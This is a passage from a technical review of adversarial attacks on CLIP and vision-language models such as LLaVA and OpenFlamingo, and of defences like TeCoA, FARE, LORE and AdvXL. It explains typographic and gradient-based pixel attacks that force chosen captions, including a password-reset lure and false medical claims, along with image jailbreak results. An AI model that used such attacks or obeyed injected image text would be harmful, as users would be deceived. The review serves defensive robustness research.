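| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Text heads always suppressed | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Text heads suppressed when unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

The last three columns show results for photographs with real written labels. Disentangling has only 180 images and PAINT has 110, so differences of a few points on those two sets may be due to chance. With the text heads always suppressed, CLIP still misclassifies 18% to 30% of the attacked photographs, though it would probably get some of them wrong without any writing.

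These figures may also overstate how well the defence works. Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to it, arguing that this isn't feasible because typographic attacks have no gradient to follow. But an attacker can vary the wording, lettering and position by trial and error, as Square Attack does with pixels.

Dyslexify also protects only the class token. LLaVA gives its language model the vectors for the individual patches, so written words may still get through. A stronger language model can help. Westerhoff and colleagues tested versions of LLaVA that all use the same image encoder. With writing in the picture, the version with 7 billion parameters chose the right object 58.43% of the time, and the one with 34 billion 84.85% of the time, so the encoder's output must still contain information about the object. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) scored 91.13% and GPT-4o (2024) scored 96.82%.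 These were simple multiple-choice questions, and other prompts could give different results.

### Nothing to read in a perturbation

Screening for text does not catch the perturbed apple because text recognition finds no word in it, though attacks on robust models sometimes produce legible text. Switching off the attention heads that process written words does not prevent pixel attacks either, because an attacker who knows about the change can use gradients through the rest of the encoder to compute a new perturbation. A defender could look for statistical traces of an attack, but the detectors that Tramèr and colleagues tested in 2020 failed against attacks designed to evade them.

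Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, give a more general reason why images are hard to defend, which is that they form a continuous, high-dimensional space that is much easier to manipulate than text made of discrete tokens. An 8-bit pixel value is also discrete, but its 256 levels are ordered and close together, so a change of one level usually alters the encoder's output only slightly, whereas replacing one word can change the meaning completely.

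### Counting images and sentences

LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, which have 338,688 colour values. With a budget of 4/255, each value can stay the same or move by up to four levels in either direction, which gives nine options. Values close to 0 or 255 have fewer options, but ignoring that, the number of allowed images is

9^338,688 ≈ 10^323,000

For comparison, take a short text prompt for the language model. Vicuna, the one in LLaVA-1.5, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The number of possible strings of 20 tokens is

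32,000^20 ≈ 10^90

Most of these strings are nonsense, but that may not matter to an attacker. Even a budget of 1/255, which allows only three options per value, gives the image about 10^162,000 variants.

The comparison depends on the length of the text, however. A string of about 72,000 tokens has as many variants as the image, but that does not mean long documents are as easy to attack as pictures. An attacker also could not try every variant of either one. A computer testing a billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶, a negligible share of 10⁹⁰.

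Nearly all the allowed images are also harmless, because random changes mostly cancel out. A larger image helps only an attacker who can work out whether to raise or lower each pixel value.

### Why gradients matter more than the count

Without a gradient, an attacker could change one pixel value at a time and rerun the network to see the effect. Testing every value once would take 338,688 runs. One gradient calculation gives the slope for every value and takes about as much computation as two runs.

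A language model has gradients too, because it represents each token as a list of numbers, but the attacker can use only the lists that belong to real tokens. Suppose each token had just one number, e, and the attacker wanted to lower a loss of (e − 1)². The current token has e = 0 and a loss of 1. The gradient shows that a slightly larger e would lower the loss, but the only other tokens are at 3 and −3. The token at 3 is in the right direction, but its loss is 4. With a pixel, the attacker could increase the value in small steps and stop near 1.

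Text attacks use the gradient as a rough guide. A common method picks promising replacements for individual tokens, runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. A string of 20 tokens has about 640,000 possible single replacements, and the best one may change after each replacement. The search can work well, but it makes slower progress per model run than PGD does on pixels.

The rounding defence in the third section separates the effect of the gradient from the effect of the number of allowed images. The set of allowed images stayed the same, but PGD failed until the attacker restored a usable gradient.

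An image can also let an attacker get around the limits of the language model's vocabulary. The visual tokens that LLaVA's language model receives do not have to match any word, and small pixel changes can move them almost continuously. Researchers reported in 2023 that chat models trained to avoid harmful answers were easier to mislead through images than through text, a finding Schlarmann and colleagues cite.

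### Making a model output a chosen caption

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, used such gradients to make OpenFlamingo write a caption of their choice. OpenFlamingo is an open vision-language model built on a CLIP encoder. They assumed a third-party attacker who has the model's weights and puts altered pictures on the internet to deceive ordinary users.

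For a chosen caption with tokens ŷ₁, ŷ₂ and so on up to ŷₘ, the attack looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that minimises

−[ log p(ŷ₁ | x + δ) + log p(ŷ₂ | ŷ₁, x + δ) + … + log p(ŷₘ | ŷ₁, …, ŷₘ₋₁, x + δ) ]

Each p is the probability the model gives the next caption token, given the image, the prompt (left out of the formula) and the earlier caption tokens. The loss is low only if every token is likely. The gradient passes back from the caption through the language model and the encoder to the pixels. APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, uses this gradient to take the next step.

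An attacker needs far fewer steps to make a caption wrong than to control what it says. Schlarmann and Hein measured both on 100 everyday photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. In their main tests, the model's captions for clean photographs scored 84.0 on CIDEr.

| APGD steps | CIDEr when any wrong caption will do | Chosen caption appears in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
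| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

In larger tests with 500 steps, the caption "Please reset your password" appeared in 51.7% of outputs at 1/255 and in all of them at 4/255. A longer caption, "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination", was harder to produce, with success rates of 4.0% and 83.8%. An output with even one wrong word counted as a failure. Schlarmann and Hein expected higher rates with more steps but lacked the resources to run them on the full set.

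OpenFlamingo can also receive example images with captions before the picture it has to describe. When the attacker could alter these examples too, the success rate for the password caption at 1/255 rose to 86.0%. The larger budget of 4/255 made little difference to untargeted attacks. They reduced the CIDEr score to 9.6 at 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255, which is below the average of 3.0 for real captions shuffled among the wrong pictures.

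A screen for suspicious text would find nothing in these images, because the message appears only in the model's answer. A filter on the output might catch a request to reset a password, but it would be less likely to catch a false description that looks harmless. The results show what an attacker with full access to the weights can do to OpenFlamingo, an undefended model from 2023, but not how often the attack would work on other systems.

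### Where written words are harder to stop

An attacker needs the weights of the target model or a similar one to compute a perturbation, but not to write a label. Westerhoff and colleagues showed 99 CLIP-style encoders the same photographs containing written words, which were not adapted to any of the encoders, and the words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. Networks of the same design scored between 68.4% and 91.8% depending on their training data, whereas the number of parameters had no clear effect.

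Written words also survive handling that can destroy a perturbation. Nine people took the photographs for that study with different phones, in different light and from different angles. Printing and photographing a picture can easily shift its colours by more than four levels. Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, so changes in opposite directions partly cancel. An attacker who knows how a system resizes images can account for resizing in the gradient calculation, but otherwise the perturbation may stop working. Fort also found that when a perturbed sticker was moved to a new picture, CLIP usually recognised the object actually shown.

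Handwriting on a physical object therefore remains a practical threat, and *Not What You Asked For* (2026) uses stickers to test a household robot. The words can also be an instruction, such as an order to ignore the user's question. A model that has to read documents and web pages can't be protected by making it ignore text. Developers train their models to resist injected instructions, but some attacks still succeed in their own laboratory tests, so this problem remains unsolved too.

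Written words are harder to stop when the attacker has no access to the model or can reach it only through a camera. Perturbations are harder to stop when the attacker has the encoder's weights, which are public for CLIP, and can deliver an image file to the system unchanged. In that case, the developer has to make the encoder itself respond less to small pixel changes.

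## Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images: TeCoA and FARE

Repeating CLIP's training with a ten-step attack on every image would multiply an already large amount of computation. Fine-tuning takes much less. It starts from the trained encoder and briefly adjusts its weights on a smaller set of attacked images. The developer then swaps the new encoder into LLaVA or any other system that used the old one. The swap works only if the new encoder's output for ordinary images stays close to the old encoder's, which the rest of the system was built to use.

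### TeCoA: training against class names

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA. It applies the min-max objective of the 2017 MIT experiments to CLIP's zero-shot classifier. The text encoder stays fixed and supplies one embedding ψ(tₖ) for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For an image x with the correct class y, training adjusts the image encoder φ to lower

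max_{‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε} −log( e^{s_y} / (e^{s₁} + … + e^{s₁₀₀₀}) ), where sₖ = cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))

Here z is the attacked image, which PGD computes. The loss is low when the embedding of z is much closer to the embedding of the sentence for its own class than to those of the other 999 sentences. Mao and colleagues report that training with this loss raised robust accuracy by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They also tried visual prompt tuning, which trains a small addition to the encoder's input and leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning did better than prompt tuning when the training used text, but worse when it didn't.

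The original TeCoA recipe trained CLIP for ten epochs with two PGD steps and a budget of 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues later trained TeCoA for two epochs with ten steps, for the same total of 20 attack steps per image. With a small CLIP model, accuracy on ImageNet images attacked at 1/255 rose from 35.8% to 53.2%. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also adopted the new settings. The TeCoA results below all come from retrained versions, so the original settings don't put the method at a disadvantage.

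TeCoA's loss involves only ImageNet's class names, so training can freely distort how the embedding relates to any other sentence, and better settings can't fix this. Schlarmann and colleagues used TeCoA to fine-tune ViT-L/14, the CLIP model inside LLaVA, at 2/255. Clean accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.2% on ImageNet, because the model had trained on its labels, but fell from 77.9% to 50.1% on a dataset of car models and from 79.2% to 51.8% on one of flower species. The average over 13 datasets other than ImageNet fell from 73.1% to 60.0%.

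The loss also doesn't constrain the length of the embedding. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the embeddings (3, 4) and (30, 40) get the same score with every sentence, and a zero-shot classifier gives the same answer for both. A vision-language model doesn't scale the encoder's features to length 1, so if fine-tuning changed the first embedding into the second, the model would receive numbers ten times larger than the ones it learned to use. A developer could fix this by retraining the layers between the encoder and the language model, but then the new encoder would no longer be a simple replacement for the original.

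### FARE: staying close to the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE, short for fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings, to avoid both faults. They keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_orig, and train the new one to lower

L(φ, x) = max_{‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²

FARE's loss is the squared Euclidean distance between the fine-tuned encoder's embedding of the attacked image and the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. It uses no class names or labels, so any collection of images would do for training. Because it measures Euclidean distance, it penalises changes in the embedding's length as well as its direction.

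A single loss covers both robustness and clean performance. The attacker may choose the clean image x itself, so the distance between the old and new embeddings of x cannot exceed the worst-case distance. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would map every clean training image, and every allowed perturbation of it, to the clean image's original embedding.

Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far the embeddings moved on 500 ImageNet images. Each figure in the table is the average squared distance from the original CLIP embedding of the clean image. The number after a method's name is its training budget, so FARE-4 was trained at 4/255.

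| Encoder | Clean image | Image attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA-2 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| TeCoA-4 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE-2 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| FARE-4 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA's embeddings are fairly stable under attack, but most of their distance from the original CLIP's embeddings is already present on clean images. FARE-4's clean embeddings are about a sixth as far from the original CLIP's by this measure.

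A short theorem connects this distance to zero-shot classification. For any image x and sentence t,

| cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ_orig(x), ψ(t)) | ≤ 2 · ‖φ(x) − φ_orig(x)‖ / ‖φ_orig(x)‖

The right-hand side can use the length of the new embedding instead, if that is greater. If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away from it, no cosine score can change by more than 0.1. The proof scales both embeddings to length 1, and the change in score can't exceed the distance between the scaled vectors. That distance has two parts, one from the gap between the unscaled embeddings and one from the difference between their lengths. Each part is at most the gap divided by the original length, which gives the factor of 2.

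The same argument works for any two vectors, so it also covers the new embedding of an attacked image. It holds for every possible sentence, whereas TeCoA's training involves only 1,000. But it gives only a worst-case limit and does not determine how small training will make the distance. Clean accuracy on ImageNet still fell from 74.9% to 70.4% with FARE-4.

Schlarmann and colleagues computed the loss only on the class token, but the vision-language model LLaVA uses the patch vectors from the second-to-last layer. Any protection of those vectors is a side effect of training the layers they share with the class token. In early experiments, including all the tokens in the loss took more memory and computation without improving the results.

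### Checking the 0.2% cost

Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that FARE uses about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training, and the training figures support this. CLIP trained for 32 epochs on 400 million images, or 12.8 billion images counting repeats. FARE makes two passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, or 2.56 million in total, which is 0.02% of CLIP's total. Under the K + 1 rule, ten PGD steps and one update take about 11 times as much compute as an ordinary update, which raises FARE's share to 0.22%.

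Counting forward passes, as for the CIFAR-10 networks, gives a slightly lower figure. The frozen encoder needs 1 pass for the clean image, the ten PGD steps take the equivalent of 20, and the final update takes the equivalent of 3. The total of 24 is eight times the compute of an ordinary update, so the share is 0.16%. Both estimates leave out the text encoder, which OpenAI also had to train and which FARE doesn't use.

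### Results inside LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

Schlarmann and colleagues put the new encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo without changing anything else. They used full access to the weights to attack 500 images from each dataset. The figures are CIDEr scores for captions on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the percentage of correct answers on VQAv2.

| System | Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
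|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FARE-2 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FARE-4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP | 79.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 48.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
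| OpenFlamingo | TeCoA-2 | 73.5 | 31.6 | 21.2 | 46.2 | 23.5 | 20.5 |
| OpenFlamingo | FARE-2 | 79.1 | 34.2 | 19.5 | 47.0 | 24.0 | 17.2 |
| OpenFlamingo | TeCoA-4 | 66.9 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 44.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| OpenFlamingo | FARE-4 | 74.1 | 30.9 | 22.8 | 46.1 | 23.6 | 21.0 |

Both methods improve greatly on ordinary CLIP. FARE's advantage over TeCoA is mainly in clean performance. With LLaVA under attack at 4/255, FARE-4 scores 40.9 on COCO and TeCoA-4 scores 35.3, but each score is 40% of that model's clean score. On VQAv2 at the same attack strength, TeCoA-4 scores slightly higher.

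Both methods still lower performance on unattacked images, most visibly in tasks that need fine detail. On TextVQA, where LLaVA has to read words in a picture, clean accuracy fell from 37.1% to 27.6% with FARE-4 and to 20.7% with TeCoA-4. On POPE, which tests whether LLaVA can tell if an object is in the picture, its F1 score fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE-4 and 72.2 with TeCoA-4. Accuracy on illustrated science questions fell only from 64.5% to 62.3% with FARE-4.

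The two methods are about equally robust as zero-shot classifiers on the 13 datasets other than ImageNet. Under the 4/255 attack, FARE-4 averages 32.4% accuracy and TeCoA-4 averages 31.9%, although FARE-4 is much more accurate on clean images (61.1% against 54.2%). Of the encoders trained at 2/255, TeCoA is more accurate under the 4/255 attack (27.0% against 20.5%). On ImageNet, TeCoA is more accurate under every attack, as expected, since it trains on the labels.

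These scores depend heavily on the attack. Schlarmann and colleagues began with 100 APGD steps in low-precision arithmetic against each of the five reference captions for an image. They then ran a more compute-intensive, high-precision attack only on the images whose captions were still good. They compared this procedure on 200 photographs with the one Schlarmann and Hein used in 2023. OpenFlamingo with FARE-4 scored 55.6 on COCO at 4/255 under the old attack, which took about five hours, and 21.7 under the new one, which took 40 minutes. Other researchers have since re-tested FARE with even stronger attacks.

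Transfer attacks did much less damage to LLaVA with FARE-4. Images perturbed to mislead OpenFlamingo with ordinary CLIP lowered LLaVA's COCO score to 25.5 when LLaVA used the same encoder, although the two systems have different language models. When LLaVA used FARE-4 instead, it scored 108.8, about the same as on clean images. The attacker in this test didn't know the encoder had been changed, but FARE's weights are public, so an attacker who did know could compute the perturbation on FARE itself.

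### Forcing a chosen sentence

For targeted attacks, Schlarmann and colleagues chose six texts, including false medical claims, financial advice and a command to send an email. They tried to make LLaVA produce each one on 25 images, using 10,000 APGD steps.

All 150 attempts succeeded against ordinary CLIP, even at 2/255, but none succeeded at that budget against the fine-tuned encoders. At 4/255, the attack succeeded five times against TeCoA-2, three times against FARE-2 and never against TeCoA-4 or FARE-4. The long attack was necessary for a fair test, because 500 steps at 2/255 succeeded only 59.3% of the time against ordinary CLIP.

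Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks are "no longer possible" once FARE replaces CLIP, but this is stronger than their evidence supports. Zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and they used only one kind of attack. An output that expressed the target text's meaning in different words would also have counted as a failure. At 4/255, untargeted attacks can remove more than half of FARE-4's caption quality, but none of the targeted attacks made the model output the chosen sentence.

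Schlarmann and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, in which a perturbed image leads the model to comply with harmful requests, using much larger perturbation budgets. With unperturbed images, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests using ordinary CLIP and 13 using FARE-4. At 16/255, it complied with 24 using CLIP and 15 using FARE-4, so the robust encoder prevented most of the increase. At 64/255, the numbers rose to 36 and 23. They call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

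### Successors to FARE

Some researchers kept TeCoA's use of text and tried to improve it. PMG-AFT adds a loss term that keeps the embeddings of attacked images close to those of the original model, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* replaces the class names with detailed captions. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight methods after fine-tuning on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. Its own method has the highest clean accuracy on most of the datasets.

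Hossain and Imteaj (2024) adapted FARE in *Sim-CLIP*, replacing the squared distance with cosine similarity. They argued that direction captures an embedding's meaning better than distance does in high-dimensional space. Their loss compares the clean and attacked embeddings from the encoder being trained, without a frozen copy of the original. An encoder could minimize this loss by giving the same output for every image. To prevent this, Sim-CLIP treats one of the two embeddings as a constant when it computes the gradient, then swaps their roles and averages the two losses.

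In Hossain and Imteaj's tests, LLaVA scored 90.3 on COCO at 4/255 with Sim-CLIP-4 and 83.5 with FARE-4. In the FARE paper, FARE-4 scored only 40.9 and ordinary CLIP scored 3.1, compared with 13.5 in the newer test, which suggests that the newer attack was weaker. Sim-CLIP-4's gain of 6.8 points may be real under that attack, but the two papers' scores can't be ranked together. In the targeted test at 4/255, one of 100 attacks succeeded against Sim-CLIP-2 and three against FARE-2, a difference too small to mean much. Sim-CLIP's loss also ignores the length of the embedding, so training can change it, which FARE was meant to prevent.

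Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found a different problem. When they trained FARE with budgets of 8/255 or 10/255, clean accuracy dropped sharply in the early stages and the encoder lost much of what it had learned before. LORE keeps FARE's loss but adds a limit on how far each clean embedding may move:

‖φ(x) − φ_orig(x)‖² ≤ ρ · ‖φ_orig(x)‖²

The developer chooses the limit ρ. A small ρ protects clean accuracy, and a larger one allows more robustness. During training, a penalty enforces the limit, and a small two-layer network sets its weight for each image. The weight rises when an embedding is outside the limit and falls when it is inside. Khodabandeh and colleagues also tried one fixed weight for all images, which gave a worse trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

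LORE's limit and FARE's theorem together imply that no cosine score can change by more than 2√ρ. At ρ = 0.1, one of the settings used for LORE, this bound allows a change of up to 0.63, so the guarantee is weak and the measured results matter more. On a small CLIP model trained at 4/255, clean accuracy averaged over 13 datasets was 50.2% for LORE and 44.7% for FARE. Under attack at 4/255, the averages were 22.5% for LORE and 18.2% for FARE.

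Adding a limit can never improve the best achievable value of FARE's loss, so LORE's gain under attack probably comes from steering training away from poor solutions where FARE gets stuck. Khodabandeh and colleagues give the same explanation. The gain was larger at high budgets. The researchers also fine-tuned DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, at 8/255. The smaller version kept 75.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet with LORE and 55.1% with FARE. Under attack at 8/255, it scored 13.7% with LORE and 8.1% with FARE.

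FARE, Sim-CLIP and LORE train the encoder without reference to the language model that will use it. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *AdPO*, attach a small language model to the encoder during training. The combined system describes the clean and attacked versions of each image. Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model to favour one answer over another, then makes the first description more likely for the clean image and the second less likely for the attacked one. A second loss trains the system to give the first description for the attacked image too. Only the encoder's weights change, so the encoder can still be used in larger systems.

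The small model has 450 million parameters, which keeps the compute needed for training close to that of earlier methods. In LLaVA, AdPO-4 scored 109.2 on clean COCO images, 65.3 at 2/255 and 47.8 at 4/255, about seven or eight points above FARE-4 each time. The gains were smaller on question answering. At 4/255, AdPO-4 answered 32.4% of VQAv2 questions correctly, compared with 30.5% for FARE-4, and did slightly worse on TextVQA. This pattern fits the training task, which was describing pictures.

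AdPO's results warrant some caution for two reasons. First, the scores listed for CLIP, TeCoA and FARE are almost all identical to those in FARE's own paper, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them and ran the attacks only on their own encoders. If so, even a small difference in the attack could favour AdPO. Second, AdPO-2 scored higher than AdPO-4 in OpenFlamingo under both budgets, although training at a larger budget should help most against the stronger attack.

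### A robust text encoder

CLIP's text encoder is also vulnerable, since changing a single character in a sentence can shift its embedding a long way. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied FARE's loss to text. Their method, LEAF, keeps the embedding of an altered sentence close to the original embedding of the unaltered one.

LEAF's attack inserts a space at 50 random positions in the sentence, one at a time, and keeps the position that raises the loss most. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that raises the loss most. This takes 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences. An established attack takes 15 to 118 seconds, depending on its settings, and leads to about the same robustness.

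The attack needs to exclude changes that create a new English word. Changing one letter can turn "cat" into "car", and an encoder that learns to treat the two sentences as equal stops distinguishing cats from cars. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed such changes, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. When they excluded them, the loss was small.

LEAF, which trains CLIP's text encoder, raised the model's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker changed one character. Because FARE and LEAF both preserve the original embeddings, developers can train the two encoders separately and then combine them. Only pairs in which both encoders were robust resisted attacks on both images and text. The robust text encoder helps with zero-shot classification, image search and image generators, but not with LLaVA, which uses only CLIP's image encoder.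 The same study applied FARE to two larger CLIP models, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, and found that it works there too.

### Robust encoders on difficult but unattacked images

All these methods train on small, computed pixel changes. In April 2026, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested whether the resulting encoders also cope better with images that are difficult for other reasons. They examined 22 models, including ordinary CLIP, four encoders trained with FARE and two with TeCoA, on three kinds of image:

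- Photographs with misleading words, either on real labels or added digitally.
- ImageNet-A, which consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs that an ordinary classifier gets wrong but people usually get right.
- Generated pictures of animals in unusual scenes, such as dogs in clothes stretching in fog. A search program had chosen the descriptions because they led to mistakes.

The tasks were classifying images, outlining objects and answering questions. The robust encoders did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. They correctly classified 34.17% of the images in ImageNet-A and 31.6% of those in RTA-100. Other researchers had measured about 55% on RTA-100 for ordinary CLIP models. SigLIP2, a newer encoder with no adversarial training, did best overall.

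The audit included no pixel attacks, so it doesn't contradict the robustness that FARE and TeCoA showed against them. It also reports results by model family instead of comparing each robust encoder with the CLIP model it came from, so differences in model size could explain part of the gap. For the outlining and question-answering tasks, Jia and colleagues attached separate components to the encoders, which they acknowledge may not reflect how a complete vision-language model behaves.

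Other evidence supports this, though. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that FARE-2 lost much of its accuracy on photographs with noise, blur and similar damage, while LORE lost less. In Schlarmann and colleagues' own tests, accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other renderings of ImageNet objects was 87.9% with ordinary CLIP, 80.2% with FARE-4 and 74.3% with TeCoA-4.

A likely reason is that the fine-tuning data is narrow. FARE keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones only on ImageNet photographs and small perturbations of them, so nothing in the loss stops the embeddings from drifting on other kinds of images.

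## Training CLIP-style encoders on attacked images from the start: AdvXL and ΔCLIP

TeCoA and FARE start from an encoder trained on clean images and adjust it using only ImageNet. Attacking the images throughout the original training instead takes far more compute. Two related projects, both involving Zeyu Wang and Cihang Xie of UC Santa Cruz, made this practical by using small images and weak attacks for most of the training.

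### Small images and weak attacks first

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, named their method AdvXL. Until then, the largest adversarially trained networks on ImageNet had about 200 million parameters. AdvXL reached a billion parameters and more than a billion images. By default, it trains a vision transformer in two stages:

1. A long pretraining stage uses images of 112 × 112 pixels and a single PGD step of 4/255.
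2. A short fine-tuning stage uses images of 224 × 224 pixels and three PGD steps of 4/255.

A vision transformer's compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches in the image. With 16×16 patches, a 224×224 image has 196 patches and a 112×112 image has 49, so the smaller image needs about a quarter of the compute.

Wang, Li and colleagues compared shrinking the image with leaving out some of its patches. They trained versions of a small transformer on ImageNet, then fine-tuned each one in the same way on full-size images. The last column gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255.

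| Pretraining images | Pretraining compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224 pixels | 100% | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Shrunk to 160 pixels | 50% | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Shrunk to 112 pixels | 25% | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Shrunk to 96 pixels | 18% | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| One large block of patches kept | 25% | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Random quarter of patches kept | 25% | 67.3% | 46.5% |

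Shrinking the images to 112 pixels cut pretraining compute by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Dropping patches to cut compute by the same amount lowered robust accuracy more, probably because a shrunken image still shows the whole object.

Pretraining with three attack steps instead of one doubled the compute but left robust accuracy at 52.5%. The smaller perturbation budget probably helped one-step training, which had collapsed at 8/255 in earlier work.

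The fine-tuning stage was essential. Without it, the network pretrained at 112 pixels had only 39.3% robust accuracy. The compute for fine-tuning was reported as about 60% of that for pretraining, which matches the ratio of patches processed but leaves out the extra attack steps. With those included, fine-tuning took slightly more compute than pretraining. Fine-tuning takes much less compute relative to pretraining in web-scale runs, where pretraining uses billions of images.

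### Captions in place of labels

Images from the web come with captions rather than class labels, so AdvXL trains the image encoder on CLIP's task of matching images with captions, with every image attacked. The text encoder was already trained on this task and stays frozen. Its size made almost no difference to robust accuracy, which was 62.2% with the smallest of three text encoders and 62.3% with the largest.

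Enlarging the network improved robustness more when the training data was more varied. On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H more than tripled the compute and raised robust accuracy from 54.7% to 54.9%. With ImageNet-21K, a set of about 13 million labelled images, the same change raised it from 58.3% to 60.5%. When Wang, Li and colleagues added ImageNet-21K without increasing the number of images processed, ViT-L still gained 1.4 points.

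The gains continued at web scale, and Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign of them levelling off. ViT-L reached 62.2% after training on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and ViT-H reached 68.2% after training on DataComp-1B, which has about 1.3 billion. The step from ViT-L to ViT-H took 4.4 times as much compute and changed the network, the dataset and the length of training together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

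Which architecture performed better also depended on scale. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, beat a transformer of similar size by 1.7 points on ImageNet alone but lost by 3.7 points with LAION-400M.

### The ImageNet records

To try for record results, Wang, Li and colleagues changed their default recipe. They pretrained on 5.12 billion samples from DataComp-1B at 84 × 84 pixels, with two attack steps. They then fine-tuned on ImageNet with three attack steps, first at 224 pixels and then at 336. Fine-tuning used about 9% of the compute.

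The networks were tested with AutoAttack on the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses. All the networks below were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, size 2 | ℓ1, size 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, ImageNet only | 78.9% | 59.6% | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-L variant, tested at 224 pixels | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
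| ConvNeXt-L variant, tested at 320 pixels | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL, ViT-H/14 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The largest AdvXL network reached 71.0% accuracy under attacks at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous best. It also led by 14.2 points under ℓ2 attacks and 12.9 points under ℓ1 attacks. A perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 2 can change four colour values from 0 to full brightness.

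Image size matters a lot in these two tests because a fixed ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget is spread over more pixels in a larger image. The ConvNeXt network gained 9.2 points under ℓ2 attacks and 11.6 under ℓ1 attacks when tested at 320 pixels instead of 224. AdvXL's networks finished training at 336 pixels, so the right comparison is with the ConvNeXt's 320-pixel results, and the 14.2 and 12.9 points come from those results.

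Setting the record took about 12 times as much compute as training the Swin-L network. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that training with full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much. The project's code page, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), has the weights of both record networks for download.

More recent lists of robust ImageNet networks include nothing close to 71.0%. Bunzel's July 2026 review covers 30 networks from RobustBench, 29 of them trained without extra data, and none scores above 64%. One of them, a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, scores 62.12%, but that figure may be too high because MeanSparse masked gradients on CIFAR-10.

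A robust classifier can still sort pictures differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. One might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers, with ten judging each picture. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, but the design guarantees an average of 50%, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches each choice. The results are more informative for 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. AdvXL was not among the four classifiers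 used to make the pictures.

### ΔCLIP's loss and three stages

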